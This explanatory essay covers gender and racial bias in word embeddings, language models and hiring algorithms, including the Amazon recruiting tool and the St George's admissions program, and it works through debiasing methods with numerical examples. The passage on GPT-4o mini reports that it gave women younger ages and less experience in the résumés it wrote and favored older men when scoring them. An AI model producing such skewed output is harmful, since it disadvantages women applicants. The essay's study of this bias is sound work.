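Garg and colleagues looked at occupations where crowd workers' stereotypes differed from the census. If the workers thought of a job as more feminine than its share of women would suggest, the word embedding usually also associated it more strongly with women than that share would suggest. The two sets of deviations had a correlation of 0.81. Embeddings made from older text also had a constant bias toward men, so even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men. Text seems to reflect both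 who does which job and what people believe about those jobs.

Age is a good way to test this because official statistics on it are fairly clear. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. But *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that human coders judged the women to be younger than the men in about 657,000 Google images covering 3,495 kinds of people, such as doctors and bankers. In service and production jobs, women were older than men in the census in every year studied, but the men looked older in the Google images.

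The pattern also appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model trained on web pages, the more closely a word for a kind of person was associated with men, the more closely it was associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models had similar patterns. Camera filters and makeup, which might make women look younger in pictures, can't explain the association in text.

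In pictures of celebrities on the film site IMDb, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. These were real ages, calculated from birth dates and dated photographs. If film studios prefer young actresses, the pictures may be a fairly accurate record of an unfair industry. The pictures of service workers, however, contradict the census.

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether the pictures affect what people believe. They recruited a representative sample of Americans, 459 of whom completed the task. Some were asked to search Google for pictures of people in various occupations and upload one for each. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an age for people in that job that was, on average, about five and a half years lower than the age given by those who uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose their own pictures, so their existing beliefs may account for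 some of this difference. But people who uploaded a woman's picture also gave lower ages than people in a comparison group who saw no pictures of workers and already thought of the job as mostly female.

Text is a rough proxy for who does which job, and its errors in that role are a kind of measurement bias. But the way people write about women and work is also part of the world, and a large collection of text records it accurately. If writers have spent a century assuming that engineers are men, that assumption is itself historical bias, even where it departs from the employment statistics. Web text contains both problems, and matching it to the census would correct only the measurement bias.

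### From embeddings to language models

Language models like ChatGPT also turn words into lists of numbers, but they adjust each word's numbers to fit the rest of the passage. Because the numbers for "nurse" change with context, researchers usually test what the model writes or how it interprets a sentence.

Many early tests used pronouns. WinoBias, a test from 2018, gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, along the lines of "The engineer thanked the nurse because she had helped," and the model had to work out whom the pronoun referred to. The correct answer fit the gender stereotype in some sentences and went against it in others. A model that did better on the first kind was relying on the stereotype.

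Such sentences may have been in a model's training data, so later researchers wrote different ones. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Hadas Kotek, Rikker Dockum and David Sun that used ambiguous sentences, where either person could be the right answer. The models' answers followed stereotypes more strongly than the makeup of the American workforce would justify.

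In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations. In the main test, they gave it 16 female and 16 male names, matched for traits such as popularity and the age they suggested. It wrote 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in all. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had about 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. Nothing in the requests except the names gave ChatGPT a reason to make the women less experienced. When it then scored the résumés, it gave the highest scores to older men, although it rated young women above young men.

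Newer tests show that some models still link occupations to gender, though the link takes different forms in different tasks. One crude test is whether a stereotype can override what a sentence plainly states. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives examples of stories that began with a nurse and "his partner" at the altar. In one, the nurse became a woman named Sarah who had looked after the groom when he had appendicitis. The paper found nine stories like this. They show that the mistake happens, but not how often, because they were picked out for containing it.

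German allows a stricter version of the test because its articles and nouns usually show whether a worker is a man or a woman. *GRUFF* (2026) measures occupational bias by how much models link an occupation to a particular pronoun when the grammar points to a different one. A guess based on the workforce might be reasonable for an English sentence about "the engineer", which leaves the gender open, but not for a German sentence that already specifies it.

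Models have more possible answers when they finish a sentence about someone's plans. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) tested Apertus-8B-Base, which had not been through post-training, the later training that developers use to shape a model's behavior. The model had to finish a sentence about a named person who had received a degree and wanted to become something. "Nurse" and "teacher" were among the most prominent endings for female names, while male names led toward jobs like soccer player. But the model leaned only moderately toward male names on "doctor", with 59% of its preference, and was nearly even on "lawyer", at 51%, so a test of "lawyer" alone would have found almost no bias.

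Gadhia and colleagues give the most detailed account of what post-training does. They studied the version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data and copies of the model from each stage. The base model went through three stages of post-training: training on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks whose answers a computer can check. At each stage, the researchers had the model write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. A second model then classified the worker's gender in each story. On stories where the right answer was known, its classification was correct 90.5% of the time.

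In nearly all of the 84 occupations studied, the share of the base model's characters who were women was already higher than the share of women in that occupation in the American workforce. Post-training raised it further. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage as in the base model, 2.8 times as high after the second and 3.1 times as high after the third. Odds 3.1 times as high would raise the share of women from 50% to about 76%, or from 10% to about 26%.

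The old stereotypes remained, even though this result looks like the opposite of the 2023 one. Across all the stages, the odds of a female character were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. Post-training made female characters more common in most occupations but did little to change how the occupations ranked by their share of women. Detecting both the stereotype and the shift toward women therefore requires checking that ranking as well as the overall number of women. Gadhia and colleagues mention a 2025 study that compared several models with Swiss employment figures and also found too many female characters, so the shift isn't unique to OLMo. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and Apertus-8B are both small models, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

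Although the models wrote about more women, they also wrote about women and men differently. When the researchers stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied. The stories about women became a little more varied after the first stage, but after the later stages their variety was not measurably different from the base model's, so they ended up less varied than the stories about men.

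The training data does not obviously explain the shift toward female characters. Gadhia and colleagues searched the roughly 2.1 million examples used in the first stage of post-training. Female words such as "she" and "woman" were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and when the examples mentioned one of the 15 occupations, the worker was usually a man. If the model had simply copied those mentions, its characters should have shifted toward men during the first stage.

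## The Amazon hiring tool

The standard example of historical bias in hiring is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and had abandoned by early 2017. The public learned of it in October 2018, when Reuters published *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which reported that the tool had learned to prefer men. Writers have since used the case to illustrate several faults, and the published facts support some uses better than others.

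### What Amazon built

Amazon was about to hire many people, and its worldwide headcount more than tripled between June 2015 and Dastin's report, to 575,700. The company set up a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, to build software that could search the web for candidates worth recruiting. The software rated each candidate from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One person familiar with the work said everyone wanted an engine that would take in 100 résumés and pick the top five, whom Amazon would then hire.

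The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught each one to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The team trained the models on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

The models learned to give little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing code. This is to be expected, since a skill that nearly everyone lists does not help to tell applicants apart. Instead, the models favored candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They penalized résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name.

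By 2015 Amazon had realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. It edited the programs to ignore particular terms that had affected the ratings, but the models might still have discriminated in other ways. Executives eventually lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a "much-watered down version" for chores like removing duplicate candidate profiles, and one source said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again with a focus on diversity. In a later account of its hiring technology, Amazon says that for some jobs it uses machine learning to move applicants forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés, and that it checks the results for each gender and race.

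### How a model could come to penalize a word

Dastin does not say what outcome the models predicted, and Amazon has not published the code or an audit. Any step-by-step explanation of the penalty is therefore a reconstruction, including the two below, which use invented numbers.

The label may have been "hired" or "not hired". Suppose that 8,000 men and 2,000 women applied for software jobs, and that recruiters hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, or 800 men and 100 women. The word "women's" appears on 200 of the women's résumés and on none of the men's. Recruiters hired the women who used the word at the same 5% rate as other women, so 10 of them got jobs. Of the 9,800 applicants who didn't use the word, recruiters hired 890, or 9.1%. The word is therefore associated with a lower chance of being hired, even though the file has no gender column.

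Logistic regression, a simple and common type of model, gives each term a weight, adds up the weights of the terms on a résumé and converts the total into a probability. If "women's" is the only term, its weight is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. The odds of getting the job are 10 to 190 (0.053) with the word and 890 to 8,910 (0.100) without it. The ratio is 0.53, so the weight is −0.64. Training produces this negative weight without any information about what the word means.

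"Executed" could get a positive weight in the same way. If it appears on 30% of the men's résumés and 10% of the women's, then recruiters hired 250 of the 2,600 people who used it (9.6%) and 650 of the 7,400 who didn't (8.8%). On its own, the word would get a weight of about +0.10. But it didn't affect anyone's chances in this example, since men who used it did no better than other men, and women who used it did no better than other women. If the model had a gender column, the weights of both "executed" and "women's" would fall to zero. Without one, the words act as proxies for gender. Setting the weight of "women's" to zero, as Amazon did with the terms it had found, would leave the positive weight of "executed" in place.

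The models may instead have been trained without any rejected applicants. The team wanted to find people on the web, so it might have compared the résumés of people Amazon had hired with the profiles of people in general. Suppose this time that recruiters hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women. The 1,000 people hired would include 200 women, and "women's" would appear on 20 of the 1,000 résumés, or 2%. Among people in general, half of whom are women, it would appear on 5% of profiles. A model that scored people by their resemblance to past hires would lower their scores for "women's" and raise them for "executed", which would appear on 26% of the hires' résumés and 20% of profiles. The model would therefore favor men even though recruiters had hired men and women at the same rate.

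Two days after the Reuters story, Goodman (2018), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that Amazon had trained the tool on the résumés of its existing engineers, who were overwhelmingly men, so it looked for more people like them. Dastin's report doesn't quite fit this description, because it refers to résumés submitted to the company, which would normally include those of applicants Amazon turned down.

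### Five anonymous sources

Almost everything known about the tool comes from five people who spoke to Dastin anonymously, and the detail about verbs comes from only one of them. Later writers have added little evidence. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (November 2026) still opens with the case and cites Dastin's story for it.

The sources and Amazon gave different accounts of whether anyone used the tool. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on the rankings alone. The first version of the story, which Arab News reprinted as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), contained no denial from Amazon. Dastin later added Amazon's statement that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". He noted that Amazon did not elaborate and did not dispute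 that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. A source at the company told The Verge that Amazon had used the tool only in trials.

These accounts may all be true. A recruiter in a trial could have looked through the tool's suggestions for people to contact without using its star ratings to judge applicants. That could still have kept women from getting jobs, because Amazon might never have contacted a woman with a low rating. But nobody has shown that it did, so the case does not prove that an algorithm rejected female applicants.

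Amazon also had reasons other than gender bias for ending the project. Dastin's sources said the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. They blamed problems with the underlying data but did not say what the problems were. The number of terms may have contributed. Even if none of the 50,000 terms had any real connection with the outcome, a standard statistical test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty would pick out about 2,500 of them. A model that gave weight to those terms would be rating people partly on coincidences. Developers can guard against this, but Dastin doesn't say whether the team did.

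The Verge's source agreed that Amazon had several reasons for dropping the project, and said the company had eventually fixed the gender problem. Dastin's sources were less confident that it had. Perhaps "fixed" meant only that the known terms no longer affected the tool's results, but without an audit there's no way to tell.

Many retellings are more definite or more detailed than the original. Fortune (2018) wrote that the team had decided it couldn't stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate, whereas Dastin's sources had said only that the edits were no guarantee against it. Goodman wrote that Amazon canceled the project after a year. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* presents the risk of further discrimination as the reason Amazon gave up, and its title implies that the tool had been in regular use. *Beyond the Algorithm*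 (2026) adds sororities and organizations such as "Women in Tech" to the penalized terms. Neither is in Dastin's report, so the additions aren't evidence of what Amazon's models did, although a model that penalized "women's" might well penalize a sorority too.

### Which kind of bias?

*Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes the low scores to the underrepresentation of female applicants in the data. Whether this explains them depends on what the models predicted. If the label was "hired" and recruiters had hired 10% of both men and women, they would have hired about 20 of the 200 applicants who used the word "women's", the same rate as everyone else. Those hiring rates would not have led the model to penalize the word, however few women applied.

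A shortage does make luck more important, especially when a team divides its data among 500 models. If one model's data included only 20 résumés with the word, and each applicant had a 10% chance of being hired, there would be a 12% chance that recruiters hired none of them. That model would probably penalize the word heavily. But luck would also lead some models to reward the word, and Dastin's sources described only a preference for men.

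If the models looked for people who resembled past hires, the shortage of women in the training data could explain the penalty by itself. Calling this representation bias would still be misleading, because the industry employed few women in technical jobs and a complete record of Amazon's past hires would have the same shortage. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) also points out that the tool was not necessarily less accurate for women than for men.

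Another common explanation is that Amazon's recruiters had preferred men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of résumé screening, uses the tool as its example of a model that learns from hiring records reflecting past discrimination. Such a preference would explain the penalty well if the model was trained to predict who was hired. Dastin reported that most of the résumés came from men, but he gave no hiring rates for men and women, and he noted that Amazon did not disclose how many of its technical staff were women. Its recruiters may have turned away capable women, but the published evidence doesn't show that they did.

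Using past hiring as a stand-in for ability may also have been at fault. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* gives two possible explanations for the difference between women's and men's hiring rates. Past hiring decisions may be an incomplete measure of how good employees are, which is measurement bias. Or women may have been discouraged from technical careers, so that fewer of them were suitable. In that case, the paper identifies the wrong as a lack of substantive equality, meaning that women did not have the same real opportunities as men, even if employers applied the same standard to everyone. The models recommended unqualified people, which suggests that they measured ability badly. But a bad measure can be equally bad for both sexes, so this alone doesn't explain the preference for men.

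Historical bias is the best description because it applies even without proof that the recruiters were prejudiced. Men dominated the technology industry, Amazon's files reflected this, and the models turned that imbalance into a disadvantage for women. This holds whether the models predicted hiring decisions or looked for people like past hires. The tool probably had a measurement problem too, because neither being hired nor resembling past hires is the same as ability. Amazon could have compared the hiring rates of similarly qualified men and women in its files to find out how much of the penalty came from its own recruiters, but it has not published any such comparison.

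### St George's Hospital Medical School

A much older case has better evidence. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first round of student selection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school's assessors were rejecting about three-quarters of applicants on the written application alone. Franglen, who was one of the assessors, hoped a program would be faster and more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules to imitate their decisions.

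In 1979 the school had both the program and the assessors grade the applicants, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. A non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average. High scores counted against applicants. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, describes one case in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020). In November 1986, he passed an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as male and "Caucasian", and the score was 19. When the same applicant was entered as female and "non Caucasian", the score rose to 37. Evans told him that the school would interview the applicant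 who scored 19 and reject the one who scored 37. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties, although this may be partly luck because the penalty for women was an average.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission published its findings on February 25, 1988. Four days later, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), a government minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures.

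Lowry and Macpherson (1988) described the findings in a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school made offers to about 70% of the applicants it interviewed, so if these 60 would have done as well as the others, the program deprived women and minority applicants of up to 42 offers a year.

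The editorial emphasized that the program had added no prejudice and had only copied what was already in the school's selection process. It based this on the program's close match with the assessors, which isn't enough to prove it. Disagreement on 5 to 10% of 2,000 applicants would affect 100 to 200 people, more than the 60 who may have lost an interview, so the program could in principle have been harsher than the assessors on women and minorities. The way Franglen built the program is better evidence. He had copied his colleagues' choices, and when an internal review questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, he replied that they came from data on earlier admissions. When Collier confronted him in 1986, he said it used to be worse.

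St George's is a case of historical bias in which the details missing from the Amazon story are known. The program was designed to match the assessors' own grading, which reflected their prejudice. That grading was an accurate record of their decisions but a biased measure of who would make a good medical student.

The applicants' later exam results support this. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants got in through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Clearing fills leftover university places once exam results are out, which means that many of the minority students at St George's had missed out in the ordinary round and won a place later on their grades.

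The mix of students at St George's helped to hide the problem. About 12% had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than its rivals. Anyone who checked only these figures would have had no reason to suspect the program.

Collier writes that a senior committee at the school reviewed the program before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. The commission criticized staff because many did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

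The investigators could read the explicit penalties in Franglen's rules, but nobody outside Amazon has had similar access to its models. The sociologist John Wrench, in a chapter of *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain* (Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks, 1993), called St George's one of the "rare and untypical cases" in which anyone could prove bias in selection, since prejudice is harder to identify in a person's head than in a program. Amazon's models were easier to examine for bias than a person's mind but harder than Franglen's rules. The team could inspect and edit their weights, but each of the 500 models had 50,000 terms, and a small credit for "executed" is less obviously discriminatory than a 15-point penalty for a foreign name.

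After the inquiry the school scrapped the program, tried to contact people it might have treated unfairly and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission also recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, because nobody could otherwise compare a school's applicants with the students it admitted. Universities began collecting this information for students entering in 1990. In the first year's figures, which Paul Taylor analyzes in the same 1993 collection, universities accepted 53.5% of white applicants and 26.7% of Black applicants. Differences in exam results explained part of the gap, but minority applicants were less likely to get a place even with the same qualifications.

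## Methods for correcting a model trained on unfair decisions

Amazon's engineers tried the most obvious correction, which was to edit their models to ignore particular terms. Other methods give some past decisions more weight, restrict the models that training can produce, change the cutoff for selection or replace the label the model learns to predict. Each method assumes a reason why the past decisions were unequal, and if that assumption is wrong, the method can leave the bias in place or add a new one.

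### Deleting gender and its proxies

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, recruiters hired 30% of the 800 men and 10% of the 200 women. Suppose that 100 of the women wrote "women's" on their résumés, 100 went to a women's college, and 60 did both. The verb "executed" appears on 30% of the men's résumés and 10% of the women's, whatever else they contain. Among applicants of the same gender, none of these terms affected the chance of being hired.

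A linear model predicts that chance by adding up a weight for each item on the résumé. The table shows the best-fitting weights, in percentage points, as the company deletes one item after another. The last column is the gap between the average predictions for men and women.

| Deleted so far | Being a woman | "women's" | Women's college | "executed" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
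| Gender | – | −11.3 | −11.3 | +1.5 | 11.6 |
| Gender and "women's" | – | – | −17.4 | +1.9 | 9.1 |
| Gender, "women's" and the college | – | – | – | +3.3 | 0.7 |

As in the Amazon example, the other terms become proxies once the company deletes the gender column. Deleting "women's" as well increases the penalty for the college by about half, while the gap falls only from 11.6 to 9.1 points. It also lowers the predicted chance for some women, from about 17% to 10% for a woman who went to the college but used neither of the other terms.

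The last deletion nearly closes the gap, but by then the model has almost no information left for scoring applicants. A real résumé contains hundreds of words. Many of them carry a little information about gender, and some of those also describe useful skills.

A company can test whether proxies for gender remain by training a second model to predict gender from the remaining data. If the test uses equal numbers of men and women, a model with no information about gender will be right about half the time. A clearly better score means that the hiring model could also infer gender, but it doesn't show that the model does so.

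In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) ran this test on 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. They trained models to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which stated the job. Then they deleted first names and words like "she", "his" and "Mr." and trained the models again. A model trained to predict gender from 42,000 of the edited biographies, with equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, was still correct 65.5% of the time using word counts, and a neural network was correct 68.2% of the time.

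The occupation labels came from the biographies, so no prejudiced recruiter had supplied them. The models still did worse on women in jobs that men dominate. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Before the deletions, the word-count model recognized 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women were just 11.6% of the surgeons it would have found for a recruiter.

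Deletion narrowed the gaps somewhat, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But the more women there were in an occupation, the better the models still did on women compared with men. Across the three types of model, that correlation fell only from between 0.82 and 0.86 to between 0.71 and 0.74. After the deletions, the neural network also put more weight on the word "women" in every occupation, much as the weights moved in the table. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the judges can still hear the candidates' shoes. Orchestras can muffle the shoes with a carpet, but deleting every word that correlates with gender would not be feasible.

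Deleting a sensitive column, such as sex, from the training data sometimes does not reduce a model's bias. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained decision trees with and without the sensitive column. One tree used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of men predicted to earn this much exceeded the share of women by 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it. The data still showed the sex of married people, because another column recorded whether someone was a husband or a wife. With Dutch census data, however, deleting the sex column cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

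### Reweighting past decisions

Kamiran and Calders also studied a method that keeps every record but changes how much it counts in training. Each record gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

where a is the applicant's gender, y is the decision, and P is a share of the file. The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination of gender and decision if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it. Women are 20% of the file and 26% of all applicants got the job, so hired women "should" be 5.2% of the file. They are only 2%, which gives them a weight of 5.2/2, or 2.6.

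| Group | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 20 | 2.60 | 52 |
| Rejected women | 180 | 0.82 | 148 |
| Hired men | 240 | 0.87 | 208 |
| Rejected men | 560 | 1.06 | 592 |

The weighted hiring rate is 52 out of 200 for women and 208 out of 800 for men, or 26% for both. During training, a mistake about a hired woman counts about three times as much as a mistake about a rejected woman. A model given only gender would predict a 26% chance of being hired for everyone.

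Another of Kamiran and Calders's methods, "massaging", changes labels instead of weights. In this file, the company would relabel 32 rejected women as hired and 32 hired men as rejected, which also gives 52 and 208. A preliminary model ranks the applicants so that the company can choose the women who came closest to being hired and the men who came closest to being rejected. But the preliminary model learns from the same biased file, so it may rank graduates of the women's college at the bottom.

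Both methods assume that the hiring rates should have been equal. Reweighting also uses the 20 hired women to represent all the women the recruiters wrongly rejected. If the recruiters never hired a woman with a career break, the reweighted file still won't contain an example of one being hired, and the model may learn to reject such women.

### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Instead of changing the data, a company can set a requirement for the model's decisions. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model selects someone, Y = 1 that the person is really suitable, and A the person's gender. The vertical bar means "among people with". Demographic parity requires that

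P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

so the model must select the same share of women as of men. Equal opportunity looks only at suitable people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the second requirement, equal opportunity, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly because they saw two serious flaws in demographic parity. First, a company can satisfy demographic parity by choosing the best men and then an equal share of women at random, which can happen by accident if it has little data about women. Second, if suitable people are more common in one group, demographic parity rules out even a perfect model, whereas equal opportunity always allows one.

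However, equal opportunity depends on an accurate record of who is suitable. Hardt and colleagues assume that Y is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. If the company uses "hired" for Y instead, a model that copied the recruiters exactly would select all 240 hired men and all 20 hired women, which is 100% of the "suitable" people in each group. It would satisfy equal opportunity while selecting men at three times the rate of women. The model would fail a test of demographic parity, which compares selection rates without using the label.

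The company can impose either requirement during training. Constrained training minimizes errors, as ordinary training does, but only among models that meet the requirement or come within some tolerance of it. The company needs to know the gender of past applicants to do this, but the finished model doesn't have to use the gender of new ones.

Hardt and colleagues adjust the score cutoffs after training instead. Suppose 80% of suitable men but only 50% of suitable women score above 60, and 80% of suitable women score above 45. Cutoffs of 60 for men and 45 for women then give suitable people in both groups the same chance of passing. Many pairs of cutoffs would do this, so the company can choose the pair whose mistakes harm it least. The method works on a model that the company can't retrain, such as a commercial language model. A common alternative for such a model is to put an anti-bias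 instruction in the prompt.

The drawback of a lower cutoff for women is that a woman with a score of 50 gets through and a man with the same score doesn't. Kamiran and Calders avoided using gender when making decisions because it seemed contradictory in a method meant to stop decisions from depending on gender, and because a company may have to defend its decisions legally. Different cutoffs can be justified if the model underrates women, since a woman's 50 may then indicate as much ability as a man's 60. But showing this requires an accurate measure of ability.

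Statistics on outcomes can't always show whether a model is treating a group unfairly. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary cases with exactly the same pattern of groups, scores and outcomes. In one, the score depends partly on group membership, or on a stand-in for it such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, it depends on wealth, which directly affects whether people repay their loans. Most people would probably object more to the first, but no test that uses only groups, scores and outcomes can distinguish them. A rule that equalizes a statistic between two large groups can also hurt people within them. Baumann identified cases where constraints meant to improve fairness made certain subgroups significantly worse off.

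### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A common objection to these corrections is that they make a model less accurate, and Kamiran and Calders proved a version of this. If a model matches every label, reducing the gap between the groups without changing the total number of people selected lowers accuracy by at least 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) × (reduction in the gap). Closing the 20-point gap in the example would therefore lower accuracy by at least 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 20, or 6.4 points. This equals 64 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same as the number of labels that massaging would change. If the company could hire more people, it could instead close the gap by accepting another 40 women, which would lower accuracy by 4 points.

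But an "error" here means only a disagreement with the recruiters. Suppose again that the women were as able as the men, so that the recruiters wrongly rejected 40 women, and that the men's labels were all correct. A model that selected the right people would disagree with the recruiters 40 times and be 96% accurate, while a model that copied the recruiters would be 100% accurate. If accuracy were measured against who was really suitable, the first model would score 100% and the second 96%.

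Kamiran and Calders acknowledged that accuracy is a debatable measure when the labels come from a biased process, but they kept it because any alternative would require assumptions about whose labels were wrong. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier research that simulated fair labels for the test data and found that fairness and accuracy then rose together.

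Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training with an equal opportunity constraint can produce the best model even when the company has only the biased labels.

Suppose the best possible rule is right about 80% of the time for both men and women, so 80% of the women it selects are suitable. If recruiters had turned away two-thirds of the suitable women, only about 27% of the women it selects would be labelled "hired". A model trained in the ordinary way would match the labels more often by rejecting these women, so it would end up rejecting every woman.

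The constraint prevents the model from rejecting all the women, because a model that selects none of the hired women must also select none of the hired men, and the men's labels are sound. For every 100 men whom the best rule would select, rejecting them all adds 60 errors, because 80 are labelled "hired" and 20 are labelled "not hired". For every 100 such women, rejecting them all appears to save about 47 errors, because 73 are labelled "not hired" and 27 are labelled "hired". There are four times as many men as women, so the model makes fewer errors in total if it keeps the best rule for both.

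The proof holds even when recruiters were severely prejudiced. If the disadvantaged group makes up no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the method works as long as the recruiters didn't reject every suitable woman.

Other corrections are less reliable in this setting. Reweighting can correct for wrong labels or for missing records of suitable women, but it can fail when the data has both wrong labels and missing records. Suppose that 30 out of 120 women are suitable, the same 25% as among the men. Recruiters reject half of the suitable women, and two-thirds of the unsuitable women are missing from the data. That leaves 60 women, of whom 15, again 25%, are labelled "hired". Every weight is therefore 1 and reweighting changes nothing, although half of the suitable women have the wrong label. Demographic parity can also fail when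 records are missing. If half of the suitable women are missing, the best rule will select a smaller share of the remaining women than of the men, which violates the constraint.

### When the true rates differ

Blum and Stangl's result depends on several conditions. The men's labels must be accurate, the company must have unlimited data, and the best rule must select the same share of each group and be equally accurate for both. The recruiters must also have rejected suitable women at random, regardless of what their résumés contained. This last condition is implausible. If recruiters rejected mothers in particular, a model could learn to reject women with career breaks and still select the same share of hired women as of hired men. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and data, provided that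 the most accurate model on unbiased data is itself fair and robust.

The main objection is that the groups may really differ. Blum and Stangl assume that suitable people are equally common in both groups, though they acknowledge that this may not be realistic everywhere. They defend the assumption for cases like arrests for some alleged offenses, where research suggests that it holds. But if worse schooling has left fewer women than men with the skills for a job, the most accurate hiring rule will usually select different shares of the suitable men and suitable women, unless it is perfect. An equal opportunity constraint would then make the company use a less accurate rule.

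This reply to the accuracy objection works when prejudiced people supplied the labels, but not when the labels are correct and the injustice happened earlier, which is the purest form of historical bias. In that case, the company may have to give up some accuracy to select more women.

### Better labels and missing outcomes

If the label is the problem, a company can look for a better one, such as employees' sales or error rates instead of past hiring decisions. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, recommend collecting several possible labels and using statistical checks and expert knowledge to choose the one with the least potential for bias. This requires that a fairer measure exist, and even an objective figure like sales depends on who gets the best customers.

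A company can also measure job performance only for the people it hired, which researchers call the selective labels problem. In the example, the company has performance data for the 260 people it hired but not for the other 740.

Suppose that 168 of the 240 hired men (70%) and 18 of the 20 hired women (90%) did well. If the company trains only on these people, it has just 20 women to learn from, all of whom met a higher standard than the men. If it counts everyone it rejected as a failure, the success rates become 21% for men and 9% for women, which reproduces the recruiters' preference for men. It could also estimate how the rejected applicants would have done from the results of similar people it hired, but this works only if the file includes everything relevant that the recruiters noticed, such as how applicants behaved in an interview.

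Hiring a few people whom the model would reject would supply some of the missing outcomes. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action because the extra chances depend on how little the model knows about someone, not on the person's group. But the benefit can take a long time to appear. In one experiment they cite, partly random strategies overtook fixed ones only at the 50th step. A company that fills a few jobs a year could not wait that long, though a bank that makes thousands of loans perhaps could.

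### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ceccon and colleagues compared the faults that these methods are supposed to correct. They damaged the training data in seven datasets in different ways and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. One dataset was US census data on income, with gender left out of the model's inputs. When the model was trained on undamaged data, the share of high earners it correctly identified was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Removing 80% of the women from the training data widened the gap to only 9 points. But relabeling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners widened it to 21 points, as much as removing every woman did. Relabeling 80% widened it to 52 points.

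Collecting more data about women may do little good while the labels remain biased. When a fifth of the favorable labels were wrong in experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, leaving out the disadvantaged group gave a similar or smaller average gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons. They warn against using this result to justify neglecting inclusion. Their "undamaged" data was a random sample of the original data, which may itself have been biased.

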